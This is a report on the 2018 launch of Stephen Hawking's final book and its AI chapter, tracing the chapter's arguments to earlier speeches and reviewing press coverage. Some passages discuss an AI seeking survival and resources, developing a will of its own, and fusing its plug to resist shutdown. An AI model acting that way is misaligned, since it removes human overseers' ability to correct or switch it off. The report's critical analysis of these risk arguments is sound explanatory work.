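# The Science Museum launch of Stephen Hawking's "Brief Answers to the Big Questions" (2018) and its warnings about AI

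## What happened at the Science Museum on 15 October 2018?

On Monday 15 October 2018, the Science Museum in London hosted the launch of *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, the last book by the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had died seven months earlier. Two of his children and three physicists who had worked with him spoke about the book and his research. The event closed with a statement that Hawking had recorded with his voice synthesiser. Much of the press coverage concerned the book's warnings about superintelligent AI and genetically engineered "superhumans". Hawking mentioned neither subject in the recorded statement.

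Hawking arrived at Cambridge in 1962 as a PhD student and stayed for the rest of his career. From 1979 to 2009 he was Lucasian Professor of Mathematics, a post Isaac Newton once held, according to the University of Cambridge's *Professor Stephen Hawking 1942 - 2018*. In 1974 he worked out that black holes have a temperature and give off radiation, which physicists now call Hawking radiation. He had motor neurone disease from his student days. It left him almost completely paralysed, so he spoke through a computer in later life. *A Brief History of Time* (1988) made him famous far outside physics and spent 237 weeks on the Sunday Times best-seller list. He died on 14 March 2018, aged 76.

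Hawking became a public voice on AI risk in May 2014, when he and fellow scientists Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek warned in The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* that success in creating AI might be the last big event in human history. That December, he said in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* that full AI "could spell the end of the human race".

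The rest of this report uses four terms from the book. Superintelligent AI is AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. An AI system has aligned goals when its goals match what people want from it. Hawking used "self-designed evolution" for a period in which people change human DNA deliberately instead of waiting for natural selection. He called the resulting people "superhumans", who would have better memory, health or intelligence, or live longer.

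### How the book came together

Millard (2018) reported for Agence France-Presse, in *Hawking's final book offers brief answers to big questions*, that Hawking started the book in 2017 and did not finish it. His daughter Lucy writes in the afterword to Hawking (2018) that he had the idea of collecting his contemporary writings in one volume. Scientists, entrepreneurs, politicians and the public had asked him the same big questions for decades, and he kept his replies in an enormous personal archive of speeches, interviews and essays. After his death, his family, his academic colleagues and the Stephen Hawking Estate completed the book from that archive. The estate thanks 24 people for helping to compile it, including the astronomer Martin Rees, the investor Yuri Milner, and Malcolm Perry and Fay Dowker, two of the physicists who later sat on the panel at the launch.

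The book has ten chapters, each with a question for its title:

1. Is There a God?
2. How Did It All Begin?
3. Is There Other Intelligent Life in the Universe?
4. Can We Predict the Future?
5. What Is Inside a Black Hole?
6. Is Time Travel Possible?
7. Will We Survive on Earth?
8. Should We Colonise Space?
9. Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?
10. How Do We Shape the Future?

The actor Eddie Redmayne, who played Hawking in the film *The Theory of Everything*, wrote the foreword. Kip Thorne, a Nobel laureate in physics and a friend of Hawking's since 1965, wrote the introduction. He says that six of the book's ten answers are deeply rooted in Hawking's science, and that the other four, on AI, survival on Earth, alien life and the colonisation of space, cannot be. Thorne still credits these four with "deep wisdom and creativity", but his distinction is a useful reminder that Hawking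 was writing about AI outside his own field of expertise.

The way the editors assembled the book also makes its contents hard to date. In his Physics World review, *Stephen Hawking's final book*, Matin Durrani found the editing seamless but kept wondering whether a given sentence was new or something Hawking had said years before. He also noticed that many chapters repeat points from earlier ones, which he attributed to Hawking not having written the book from the start as a continuous story. In a note at the front, the publisher says that the book draws on Hawking's archive, but Durrani still could not tell which parts were old.

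John Murray published the book in Britain, and Bantam published it in the United States. It went on sale on Tuesday 16 October, the day after the launch. Hachette UK's *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* (2018) and Penguin Random House's *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* (2018) both give 16 October as the publication date.

### The panel

Accounts of 15 October use several names for what took place. The museum itself, in the Science Museum's *Stephen Hawking on how to shape the future of humanity*, called it a press conference. Harvard University's *Professor Andrew Strominger Participates in Press Conference* has that phrase in its headline and then, in the text, "a panel discussion at the launch". It was one event, with one set of speakers. (The technology news site Verdict had earlier carried notice of a different launch on the same day, at the Royal Institution, with tickets by prize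 draw. The event that reporters went on to describe was the one at the Science Museum.)

The launch took place in the museum's Imax auditorium. The audience was more mixed than the term "press conference" suggests. In *Posthumously publishing Hawking*, Demming (2018) remembered climbing the stairs behind an elderly woman with a stick, with a schoolgirl at the back of the group. Mary Archer, who chaired the museum group's trustees, introduced the event, and Roger Highfield, the group's director of external affairs, chaired it. The panellists were Lucy Hawking and her younger brother Timothy; Malcolm Perry of Cambridge and Andrew Strominger of Harvard, who had both written papers with Hawking; and Fay Dowker of Imperial College London, once his PhD student.

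Lucy Hawking described the book as a kind of reply to the reception of *A Brief History of Time*. People had asked her father the same questions for thirty years, and the aim was to collect his clearest and most authentic answers. Millard reported her as saying, in effect, that they all wished he were there to see it. She said that he had worried about people becoming more local in their thinking while the challenges were global, and she called the book a call to unity. Demming reports her saying that he stayed an optimist to the end because he had faith in people. Timothy Hawking said that his father had a lively sense of humour and hated to be alone, and that while reading the chapters he could hear his father's voice "leaping off the page", a phrase the Jersey Evening Post also quoted.

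The three physicists talked about Hawking's research and what it was like to work with him. His last paper, *Black Hole Entropy and Soft Hair* (2018), whose co-authors included Perry and Strominger, had come out the week before. The audience watched an animation about it, narrated in Hawking's artificial voice.

The paper addresses a problem that Hawking himself created. A black hole gives off Hawking radiation, loses mass and eventually evaporates. By his original calculation, the information about whatever fell in disappears with it. Quantum mechanics does not allow information to disappear, so one of the two accounts must be revised. Perry told the audience that Hawking had seen this conflict himself.

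Hawking had added to the puzzle by showing that a black hole has an entropy equal to one quarter of the area of its event horizon, the surface from which nothing can return. In units that set the constants of nature to one, this is S = A/4. Entropy measures how many different internal arrangements an object could have while looking the same from outside, and for a black hole the number is enormous. Yet in the standard picture black holes are, as Strominger put it, bald and featureless, with nowhere to keep so much information. In 2015 Hawking and his collaborators proposed that the information could be stored at the horizon in particles with practically no energy, which they called soft hair. The new paper contains a calculation of the entropy along these lines. Strominger called it a step in the right direction, but whether soft hair could hold enough information to remove the conflict was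 still an open question.

Strominger also reassured anyone who found this difficult by saying that Einstein had written a "spectacularly wrong paper" on black holes 25 years after their discovery. Dowker said Hawking's legacy ranged from cosmology to condensed matter and information science. She also said he was ready to admit mistakes and would change his mind "if you could convince him with rigorous calculation".

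The questions Demming recorded were personal ones for Lucy Hawking. Asked which question had mattered most to her father, she answered, "Will people understand my answers?" Another was about his resting place. Stephen Hawking had written that the simplest explanation is that there is no God, but his ashes lie in Westminster Abbey, between Isaac Newton and Charles Darwin. She thought he would be happy with the company.

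Neither the museum nor Demming nor Millard reported the panel discussing AI or genetic engineering. The three academics on stage were there to talk about theoretical physics, which may explain this.

### The launch message

Hawking's own voice came last, from the Imax screen. Lucy Hawking said in ITV News' *Stephen Hawking delivers final message on challenges of future* that she turned away because tears were forming in her eyes. The museum published the text, about 600 words long, and reporters' quotations differ from it only by an occasional word.

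Hawking begins with his childhood habit of taking toys apart to see how they worked, though he couldn't always put them back together. He thinks he learned more from this than a child today would from doing the same to a smartphone. He says his life's work has been the same activity on a larger scale. He was slow to learn to read and his handwriting was untidy, but when he was fourteen, Dikran Tahta, a teacher at his school in St Albans, encouraged him to think creatively about mathematics.

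He then warns that science and education are "endangered now more than ever before". He blames cuts in science funding brought on by the financial crisis and austerity, which he says have badly hurt the fundamental sciences. He also fears that Britain is becoming insular and remote from the places where progress happens. He names Brexit and Donald Trump as new forces acting on immigration and education, and sees in them "a global revolt against experts, which includes scientists". The Associated Press report carried by WRAL TechWire opened with this part.

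He then asks what lies ahead for the young, and says that their future will depend more on science and technology than that of any earlier generation. He lists the problems they will have to deal with:

- global warming
- space and resources for a growing population
- the rapid extinction of other species
- the need for renewable energy
- the degradation of the oceans
- deforestation
- epidemic diseases

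Hawking says that these are "just to name a few", so he does not claim the list is complete. Still, it was an obvious place to warn the audience about AI, and he did not do so. He also does not mention genetic engineering anywhere in the message. He comes closest to either subject when he hopes for cures for conditions that currently have none, and when he says he sees no boundaries to what "life and intelligence can accomplish in our universe".

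Hawking spends the rest encouraging his listeners. He says people might mine rare metals on the Moon and set up an outpost on Mars, and that they should look outwards to the universe while trying to fix the problems on Earth. Nobody knows who will make the next great discovery, he says, and wider access to science improves the chances of finding the new Einstein, "wherever she might be". He ends by telling his listeners to look up at the stars and not down at their feet, to be curious and not to give up.

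Hawking had said some of this before. The University of Cambridge recorded him using the lines about the stars almost word for word in 2017, at a Cambridge conference for his 75th birthday. Tes' *Watch Professor Stephen Hawking praise the inspirational maths teacher* (2016) reported in March of that year that he had told the story of Tahta in a video for an international teaching prize. The video's transcript, published by AMSI, an Australian mathematics institute, includes the same line about an exceptional teacher behind every exceptional person as the launch message.

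The New Daily's *Stephen Hawking warns from beyond the grave of threats* (2018) described the message as excerpts from the book, and comparing the two texts supports this. The message's opening lines match the book's introductory essay, and nearly everything else matches Chapter 10, "How Do We Shape the Future?". The overlap alone does not show whether Hawking recorded passages from a draft of the chapter or the editors later based the chapter on a speech he had already given.

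The message that the museum audience heard leaves out what the book says about AI between two of the sentences they share. In the message, Hawking goes straight from the hope for new cures to the remark about boundaries. In the book, several pages separate those sentences. There he names the rise of AI and the move into space as two developments that will shape the future of humanity, and writes that superintelligent AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to people. The message also omits what those pages say about nuclear war, the colonisation of other planets and the computer technology that gave Hawking his voice, so the gap is poor evidence that anyone wanted to keep AI in particular out of it.

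## What does the book say about AI and "superhumans", and how much of it was new?

Very little of what the book says about AI and superhumans was new. The warning about AI is in Chapter 9, "Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?", and most of its sentences about risk also appear, often word for word, in texts that Hawking wrote, signed or delivered between 2014 and 2017. The passage on superhumans is in Chapter 3, which is about alien life, and comes from a 1996 lecture. Some parts of the AI chapter's argument are much stronger than others.

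### The argument of the AI chapter

Hawking sees no significant difference between how an earthworm's brain works and how a computer computes, and he believes that evolution rules out any "qualitative difference" between a worm's brain and a human one. If he is right about both, computers can in principle match or exceed human intelligence. But gradual evolution can still produce abilities that differ in kind, and Hawking himself gives a possible example in Chapter 3, where he ranks the arrival of language with the arrival of DNA.

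Later in the chapter, Hawking makes the better argument that no physical law stops particles from being arranged to compute better than those in a human brain. Anyone who accepts this and still thinks that computers cannot match people has to believe that thinking involves something besides computation. The physicist Roger Penrose, who had worked with Hawking on the origin of the universe, does believe that. Hawking took up the disagreement in April 2017, when he answered questions after a video speech to a technology conference in Beijing. According to the transcript in 知识分子's *霍金最新演讲* (2017) ("Hawking's latest speech"), he said that computers' wins at chess and Go show that there is no essential difference between brain and computer, contrary to Penrose's opinion. But those wins show only that machines can beat people at these games, which Penrose could accept without changing his mind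 about brains.

Next, Hawking gives a date. If computers continue to obey Moore's Law (strictly an observation about how many transistors fit on a chip), their speed and memory will double every eighteen months, and he thinks they are likely to overtake people in intelligence at some point in the next hundred years. A century contains about 67 periods of eighteen months, so the growth would be

2^(100/1.5) ≈ 10^20,

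or a hundred billion billion.

Hawking had used a slower rate in May 2015, in the speech that supplied much of the chapter. Tegmark (2015), in *Hawking AI speech*, described it as a talk at a Google conference outside London. Tech Monitor quoted Hawking there as saying that speed and memory double every two years, which makes 50 doublings in a century and a factor of about 10^15. The book's projected growth is a hundred thousand times larger than the speech's, but both forecast a hundred years, so the forecast evidently never depended on the arithmetic.

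To predict from Moore's Law when computers will match human intelligence, Hawking would have needed to know how much computing human intelligence takes and how far present machines fall short, and he gives neither number. The machines would also need the right algorithms, since a vastly faster computer running a chess program plays better chess but does nothing else. Faster hardware does help researchers find better algorithms, because they can try more ideas and train larger systems, so Moore's Law is some evidence of progress to come, but it isn't enough to support the forecast alone.

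Hawking's own account also casts doubt on the condition. In Chapter 7 he writes that Moore's Law clearly cannot go on for ever and "has already begun to slow". He expects rapid improvement to last until computers are about as complex as the human brain. But he ends the same discussion with a second timetable, saying that not much of the change he foresees, in computers or in people, will happen in the next hundred years.

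The book omits Hawking's most careful statement on the timing of human-level AI. In October 2015 he answered readers' questions on Reddit, and *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprinted his answers. He said AI researchers had no consensus on how long it would take, and he advised people not to trust anyone who claimed to know for sure that it would, or wouldn't, come in their lifetime.

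Hawking then writes that an AI better than people at designing AI could improve itself without their help. This could set off an intelligence explosion, a rapid growth in ability. He imagines it ending in machines whose intelligence exceeds ours by more than ours exceeds that of snails. He credits the mathematician Irving Good with realising in 1965 that machines could repeatedly improve their own design.

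Whether there is an explosion depends on how hard each improvement is compared with the last, which Hawking doesn't discuss. If each redesign adds half as much ability as the one before, the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and their sum never passes 2. If each adds more than the one before, the total keeps growing until something else stops it. Gains could grow because the designer gets cleverer, or shrink because the easy improvements get used up. Hawking writes that we "may" face an explosion, which is about as much as the argument supports.

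In the 2015 speech, Hawking said that computers would probably overtake people, and that "when that happens" we would need to ensure that their goals were aligned with ours. The book places the snail comparison, which came from the Reddit answers, between those two sentences. Read literally, the passage now says that the work on aligned goals begins when the machines are already far beyond us. Hawking can hardly have meant this, since he ends the chapter by urging people to plan ahead and get things right the first time.

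Hawking writes that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". He asks the reader to imagine running a hydroelectric project that will flood an anthill. The person in charge has nothing against ants, but they drown because protecting them isn't part of the project's goal.

The anthill analogy is a good reply to anyone who thinks a dangerous AI would have to hate people, but it explains less about why an AI's goals would conflict with ours. Hawking addressed that on Reddit, citing the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Surviving and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, so an extremely intelligent AI would probably try to do both, and might take some of our resources. The book reuses the anthill analogy without including Omohundro's point.

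A few paragraphs before the anthill, Hawking worries that AI could develop "a will of its own" that conflicts with ours. He doesn't separate this danger from the one in the anthill example, where the dam builder is pursuing exactly the goal of the project. An AI with a will of its own has moved away from the goals that people gave it. Both could happen, but preventing the anthill danger would mean working on choosing the right goals, while preventing the other would mean working on keeping those goals in place.

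Hawking concludes that safety research must come before strong AI is built. He writes that if a superior alien civilisation texted to say it would arrive in a few decades, we would not just tell it to call when it got here and promise to leave the lights on. People made repeated mistakes with fire before they invented the fire extinguisher, he argues, but they may get only one chance with nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and strong AI.

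This conclusion holds up fairly well despite the weaknesses in the earlier steps. It requires a real chance of an irreversible disaster and some prospect that early research would make it less likely. It doesn't depend on the hundred-year timeline or even on an explosion being probable. The assumption about early research is more open to question, because it is hard to know which research will help with machines that nobody yet knows how to build. Hawking's best reply, again on Reddit, was that the work might take decades, so it should not wait until the night before someone switches on the first strong AI.

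The chapter also discusses nearer dangers and possible benefits. Hawking asks whether cheap autonomous weapons will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and what the stock market's computer-driven Flash Crash of 2010 would look like in defence. But he also thinks AI could help to eradicate disease and poverty, and perhaps undo some of the damage industrialisation did to nature. He describes research on silicon implants that would let people with spinal-cord injuries move their bodies by thought. He also expects people to communicate through brain-computer interfaces, a subject with personal relevance for him. He writes that using electrodes on the skull is like looking through frosted glass, and that implants work better but risk infection.

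Hawking's optimism about AI varies between chapters. In Chapter 9 he says that, although he is a well-known optimist, he is "not so sure" about the view that people can control the pace of technology and realise AI's benefits. In Chapter 10 he writes that, as an optimist, he believes people can create AI for the good of the world.

### Where the AI chapter came from

The material for the whole book came from Hawking's archive, and much of the source material for this chapter is public. The earliest source is *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, the May 2014 article in The Independent that he wrote with Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek. That December he told the BBC that humans "couldn't compete, and would be superseded", a line included in *Stephen Hawking on A.I*, a page of his quotations.

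The next month he signed an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The institute, a non-profit that Tegmark led, now dates the letter to October 2015 on its website, but *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), recorded it on 11 January. The May 2015 speech, transcribed in *Making AI Could Be the Biggest and Last Event in Human History* (2021), reused much of the 2014 article. In October 2016 Hawking spoke at the opening of a Cambridge research centre on the future of intelligence. The University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* contains the text of that speech.

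| Passage in the AI chapter | Earlier text | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Alien message; "who controls it" | Article in The Independent | May 2014 |
| Humans "superseded" | BBC interview | December 2014 |
| Survey of AI research | Future of Life Institute open letter | January 2015 |
| Earthworm; a hundred years; fire extinguisher | Google conference speech | May 2015 |
| Anthill; snails | Reddit answers | October 2015 |
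| "A will of its own" | Cambridge speech | October 2016 |
| Account of the open letter; European Parliament on robots | Beijing speech | April 2017 |

"Who controls it" refers to Hawking and his co-authors' statement that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on whether anyone can. Some of the old sentences became stronger as he reused them. In 2014 the four scientists imagined AI "developing weapons we cannot even understand". In the 2015 speech and the book, AI is "potentially subduing us" with those weapons. Other sentences were dated by the time the book came out. When Hawking writes that little serious research has gone into these issues but "this is now changing", "now" refers to May 2015.

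The book's two-paragraph survey of AI research and its achievements probably came from the open letter via the Beijing speech. A virtuous cycle of investment "takes hold" in the letter but "evolves" in both the speech and the book, which also share other departures from the letter's wording. The speech also contains the book's description of the letter as "informative but not alarmist", a phrase that does not appear in the letter.

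Other signatories had described the letter in the same spirit. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to it, told Popular Science that the popular press had focused on the extreme idea of AI taking over, which was "not that big of a worry for us" (*An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence*). It was a big worry for Hawking, so his signature beside Selman's shows little more than agreement that the research was needed.

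Tegmark (2015) had already used the anthill example early that year in *Let's Get Prepared!*, where he wrote that people don't generally hate ants, but that if they want to build a hydroelectric dam where there is an anthill, it is too bad for the ants. He used the fire extinguisher example in the same essay. Tegmark and Hawking had written together in 2014, and Hawking sat on the institute's scientific advisory board, so their shared examples are unsurprising. The published texts don't show who thought of them first.

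The chapter's pages on megacities, same-day delivery and digital avatars do not appear in any of these earlier texts. They are also the least relevant to whether AI will outsmart us.

One change is substantive. In 2014 Hawking and his co-authors wrote that AI might transform the economy and bring "both great wealth and great dislocation". In the 2015 speech and the book, he says AI may automate our jobs and bring "both great prosperity and equality". The later wording replaces dislocation with a second benefit, although "both" still suggests a contrast.

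Hawking was less cheerful five months after the speech, when a Reddit user asked him about unemployment. He answered that everyone could live in luxurious leisure if people shared the wealth that machines produced, but that most could end up miserably poor if the machines' owners lobbied successfully against sharing it. He said the trend so far seemed to be towards the second outcome, with technology driving "ever-increasing inequality". In Cambridge in 2016 and again in Beijing in 2017, he said that AI would bring "great disruption to our economy". The book leaves out that sentence but includes the ones before and after it in the Beijing speech, which are about humans being superseded and AI having a will of its own.

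It is unclear from the texts whether Hawking or an editor made the cut. Chapter 10 does contain a warning about a "tiny super-elite" who alone understand advanced technology. However, the AI chapter is a poor guide to what Hawking was telling audiences about jobs in his last years.

### The superhumans

Chapter 3 is mostly about whether intelligent life exists elsewhere, and it introduces the superhumans as part of a history of evolution. Hawking divides this history by how information passes from one generation to the next. For about three and a half billion years, it passed through DNA, shaped by natural selection. For about the last 10,000 years, people have also passed it on through language and writing, which is far quicker.

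Hawking estimates that human genes hold perhaps 100 million bits of useful information, where one bit is the answer to a yes/no question. A paperback novel holds about two million bits, so the genes hold about as much as fifty novels. A national library of five million books holds ten trillion bits, or 100,000 times as much as the genes. He estimates that the useful information in human DNA has changed by about one bit a year, while English-language publishers add about a hundred billion bits a year, most of which he calls garbage.

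Hawking thinks the aggressive instincts that helped our ancestors survive could now destroy us, with nuclear war the most immediate danger, and that there is no time to wait for natural selection to make people cleverer and kinder. He expects humans to design their own evolution instead, with scientists first repairing defects that involve a single gene, such as cystic fibrosis. Intelligence probably depends on many genes and will be much harder to change, but he is sure that people will learn during this century how to modify both intelligence and aggression.

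Hawking thinks that laws will probably forbid this and that some people will do it anyway. "Once such superhumans appear, there are going to be major political problems", he writes, because everyone else won't be able to keep up. He presumes that the unimproved will "die out, or become unimportant", while a race of self-designing beings keeps improving itself ever faster.

Hawking's argument has a large gap at the word "presumably". People who lose a competition for jobs or status do not usually stop having children, so he would need another reason to expect them to die out. It is easier to imagine them becoming unimportant, but that depends on how large the improvements are and how many people can get them, and he discusses neither.

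In Chapter 7, Hawking says he is not advocating human genetic engineering as a good thing. He predicts that someone somewhere will design improved humans within the next thousand years, unless there is a totalitarian world order. This timeline is compatible with Chapter 3 if people learn the technique this century and take much longer to redesign the species, but a reader of Chapter 3 alone would expect superhumans much sooner.

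*Life in the Universe* (Hawking, 1996) already contained nearly all of Chapter 3, including the superhumans, the major political problems and the dying out. Most of the edits update the text. "The next century" became "this century", and fifty Mills and Boon romances became fifty Harry Potter books. Scientists were still mapping human DNA in 1996 and had finished by 2018.

Two small edits matter more. In his 1996 lecture, Hawking said that laws against human genetic engineering "will be passed"; in the book this became "will probably be passed". He also said in the lecture that "this race", meaning the self-designing beings, might spread to other planets if it didn't destroy itself. The book has "the human race" instead, so its readers could think he meant us rather than our replacements.

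Hawking's description of superhumans also foreshadowed his warning about AI. In his 1996 lecture, he described beings who improve themselves "at an ever-increasing rate" while ordinary people are unable to compete. In 2014 he told the BBC that AI would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate and that humans couldn't compete. He had also said in the lecture that machines sent to other stars might design themselves, but the book omits that sentence.

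The book also lacks Hawking's clearest comparison of AI and superhumans, which he made in the 2015 speech. Just after mentioning the doubling of computer power, he said that human intelligence might also increase through genetic engineering, "but not so fast". He still expected computers to overtake people, so by his reasoning superhumans would probably come later.

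## How did the press report the launch and the book?

Most of the early headlines about superhumans and AI came from an extract that the Sunday Times printed on 14 October, the day before the launch. Reporters at the museum wrote mainly about science, Brexit and Donald Trump. After the book went on sale on 16 October, the coverage widened to God and climate change, and reviewers disagreed about how good the book was.

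The early stories probably relied on the extract because few journalists had the book. Durrani, who reviewed it for Physics World, wrote that John Murray made the magazine go to some trouble to get a preview. Brooks (2018), in *The hawking of Stephen*, complained that the publishers treated the book like a luxury product and let reviewers see it only days before the launch.

### Superhumans on Sunday

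*Stephen Hawking's last fear was rise of the superhuman* (2018), on the blog Fresh Science Trends, is a copy of the news story that the Sunday Times ran with the extract. The story called the rise of superhumans Hawking's "final prediction", although he had made it in a lecture 22 years earlier. According to the story, he also suggested that wealthy people would soon be able to edit their own and their children's DNA.

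Hawking doesn't mention wealth in the passage on superhumans. In *Stephen Hawking feared race of ‘superhumans’ able to manipulate their own DNA*, Stanley-Becker (2018) pointed out to Washington Post readers that the reference to wealth came from the news story, not the extract. But near the top of the same report, he wrote that Hawking worried about the wealthy controlling genetic engineering.

Other outlets then repeated the idea as Hawking's own. On Monday, Reisinger (2018) wrote in Fortune, in *‘Self-Designed Evolution.’ Stephen Hawking Feared the Rise of Genetically Modified Superhumans*, that Hawking thought people, "and especially the wealthy", could alter human genes. The same day, the Greek news site Protothema ended the headline of *Stephen Hawking’s final warning from beyond the grave* (2018) with "Beware of super-rich superhumans". Hawking did not say here that rich people would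 be the first to buy such a treatment, though they may well be if it is expensive.

Differences in wording indicate which outlets had read the extract. Hawking wrote in the extract that "there are going to be significant political problems" once superhumans appear. The news story shortened this, inside quotation marks, to "there will be significant political problems". The shorter version appears in Press Trust of India's *Stephen Hawking had warned against 'superhumans' from beyond the grave* and The Week's *Stephen Hawking predicted race of superhumans*, so both were probably quoting the news story, directly or second-hand. The Houston television station KHOU used the longer version.

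Some reporters also reversed Hawking's point about aggression. Reisinger wrote that people could be made "extremely intelligent or even aggressive". Letzter (2018), in *Stephen Hawking Said 'Superhumans' Will Replace Us. Was He Right?*, wrote that people would start to make humans "more aggressive and dangerous". In the book, Hawking wants people to become "better natured", so he evidently meant less aggression.

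None of these stories mentions the 1996 lecture. Press Trust of India called the superhumans Hawking's "last prediction", and Protothema claimed that the idea had occupied much of his thinking in his last days. InsideHook's *Late Physicist Stephen Hawking Predicted Race of "Superhumans"* described the essays as "recently unearthed". The Sunday Times connected his comments with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which it said was six years old. Hawking does mention CRISPR in the AI chapter, but he wrote the superhumans passage 16 years before the tool existed.

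The Sunday Times asked scientists for their reactions. Martin Rees, who had helped with the book, called modifying the genome "a remote, risky and dubious project" because most characteristics depend on many genes. He noted that a Californian sperm bank offering sperm from Nobel laureates had closed for lack of demand. The closure is weak evidence, because parents who don't want a laureate's child might still want an improved version of their own. The point about genes is stronger, but Hawking makes it himself in the same passage and expects scientists to overcome the difficulty this century.

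Chris Rapley, a climate scientist at University College London, was much more enthusiastic than Hawking. He thought enhanced humans might be able to act rationally on environmental problems that ordinary people could not solve. In that case, he said, the demise of unaltered humans would be necessary to protect the planet. The Sunday Times said that "other scientists" welcomed the predictions, but Rapley was the only supporter it quoted. Press Trust of India changed the phrase to "many scientists" and left out Rees.

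Letzter interviewed Matthew Willmann, a biologist who ran a plant-engineering facility at Cornell University. Willmann was frustrated that Hawking had made frightening predictions about a technology with such large benefits. He thought superhumans were possible but a long way off. One reason was that he and his colleagues learn what genes do by first creating many plants with damaged genes, which they can do because "plants don't cry". This is a good reason to expect slow progress in people, though researchers can also learn something by comparing people whose genes already differ.

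### Brexit and Trump on Monday

The launch led to quite different headlines. Global News' *Stephen Hawking warns science is under threat in posthumous message* and Dalton (2018), in *Stephen Hawking warns world ‘in danger’ from Trump and Brexit*, both focused on what Hawking had called a global revolt against experts. Neither report mentions AI or superhumans. Dalton's headline in the Independent slightly exaggerated the warning, since Hawking had said that science and education were in danger, not the world.

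The main exception was the Agence France-Presse report by Millard, who covered the launch and then summarised the book, including its warnings about AI and superhumans. He clearly attributed those warnings to the book, but a hurried reader could have thought they were part of the event. He also reported Hawking as saying that computers will overtake people in the next hundred years, whereas Hawking wrote that this was likely if Moore's Law continued.

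### AI, God and climate change from Tuesday

With the book on sale, reporters could choose from all ten chapters. CBS News' *In posthumous message, Stephen Hawking warns of "reckless indifference to our future"* opened with one of the book's passages on climate change, which CBS had found through Vox, and then turned to the launch message. The headline could easily give the impression that the museum audience had heard the phrase "reckless indifference to our future".

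CBS reported that Hawking considered climate change the greatest threat to the world, while Stanley-Becker had reported that Hawking's greatest concern was an asteroid collision. SlashGear's *Stephen Hawking's Final Warnings* listed both threats, and said that we have no defence against an asteroid and that climate change would be our own fault. Futurism covered superhumans, "Killer AI" and religion in one short article that linked to an Esquire story headed "There Is No God".

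Reports on AI also drew different points from the chapter *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*. In it, Hawking writes that AI could help eradicate disease and poverty, and that the real risk is competence rather than malice. The table compares six reports, three of them published before the book went on sale.

| Report | Includes AI's benefits | Includes "competence, not malice" | Indicates that the material was old |
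|---|---|---|---|
| KHOU | Yes | No | No |
| Stanley-Becker | Yes | No | No |
| Millard | No | No | Yes, mentions the archive |
| The Washington Times (2018) | No | Yes | No |
| SlashGear | No | Yes | No |
| Futurism | No | No | Partly, says he "reiterates" his fears |

None of the six included both the benefits and the point about competence. KHOU also changed what Hawking had said about the benefits, reporting that AI could prove "huge" for humanity so long as restrictions controlled how quickly it grew. Hawking calls the potential benefits huge without that condition, and he asks for research rather than limits on how quickly AI grows.

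Cheryl Chumley's column in The Washington Times explained Hawking's point about competence best. She quoted the anthill analogy and added an example in which an AI assigned to keep a family safe locks them in the house. But she also summed up the book as a warning that AI would "soon rule", although Hawking gave a timeframe of up to a hundred years.

Michael Knowles's Daily Wire article, *Stephen Hawking Warns Of Killer Cyborgs From Beyond The Grave*, was the least faithful to the book. He wrote that Hawking was warning of an "imminent cyborg apocalypse", but the passage he quoted in support is about AI overtaking humans and mentions neither cyborgs nor killing.

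Futurism promised to show how experts evaluated Hawking's predictions, but its main quotation on gene editing was from 2015, when George Daley of Harvard Medical School told a summit that the world would probably need new international oversight to avoid a "Brave New World". On AI, it quoted Richard Socher, who taught machine learning at Stanford, as saying that there was no reason yet to worry about self-conscious algorithms that set their own goals. His comment addresses Hawking's worry about an AI with a will of its own, but not the anthill analogy.

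When Hawking first used that analogy, on Reddit in 2015, The Independent ran a headline saying that AI could wipe out humanity and that "humans will be like ants". He had been replying to a teacher who was concerned that people mistook Hawking's views for a belief in "Terminator-style" evil AI. Hawking began his reply, which Tegmark reprinted, by agreeing that the media often misrepresent what people say. The book reuses the rest of the reply but omits that remark.

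### The reviews

Reviewers had read the whole book, but they came away with very different impressions of Hawking's views on AI. Brooks, writing in the New Statesman, called his observations "curiously prosaic", citing his statement that AI can advance every area of science and society but will also bring dangers. The example is fair, but it is one of the flattest passages in a chapter that also contains the anthill and the alien text message. Brooks also found Hawking "strangely timid" on genetic engineering, which few readers of the previous month's headlines would have expected.

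In *Why brief answers are sometimes not enough*, the original version of his review for New Scientist, Ball (2018) found the AI chapter too close to science fiction. He compared Hawking's fears to Skynet, the hostile computer system in the Terminator films, and objected that Hawking simply assumed the brain was like a computer. Hawking does give reasons for this assumption, though not very good ones. The Skynet comparison fits his worry that AI could develop a will of its own better than it fits his anthill analogy.

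Ball also mentioned the joke that ends the chapter. Hawking asks whether people could always pull the plug, and answers with a story about a computer that declares itself God and fuses the plug. Hawking gives no other answer, although Omohundro's point about survival would have been a serious one.

The physicist Marcelo Gleiser (2018), in *‘Brief Answers to the Big Questions’ Is Stephen Hawking’s Parting Gift*, took almost the opposite view from Ball. He told NPR's audience that Hawking's optimism "permeates every page", and that Hawking believed, despite some worry, that people would develop a positive relationship with intelligent machines. This description fits the book's last chapter better than its AI chapter. Durrani took Hawking to mean that AI would probably outsmart us, so we should embrace the prospect and plan carefully for side effects. He called the book Hawking's manifesto,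 "optimistic, upbeat and visionary".

Other reviewers shared Durrani's trouble with how the editors had assembled the book. Brooks could not tell where Hawking's words ended and those of his family and colleagues began. Jonathan Butterworth, in a mixed review for the Guardian, wished for tighter editing because the book repeated explanations and phrases. He called it a "missed opportunity" and a badly remixed "best of" collection.

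The family had never promised new material. Their aim was to collect Hawking's clearest answers, which Demming admitted "may sound like a disclaimer for novelty", though she still expected a tantalising read. Robin Tatu wrote in *Parting Shots* that much of the material would be familiar to readers, and quoted Lucy Hawking's afterword in support. The stated aim is a good reply to complaints that the book is unoriginal, but it doesn't excuse the missing dates, which a page of sources at the back could have supplied.

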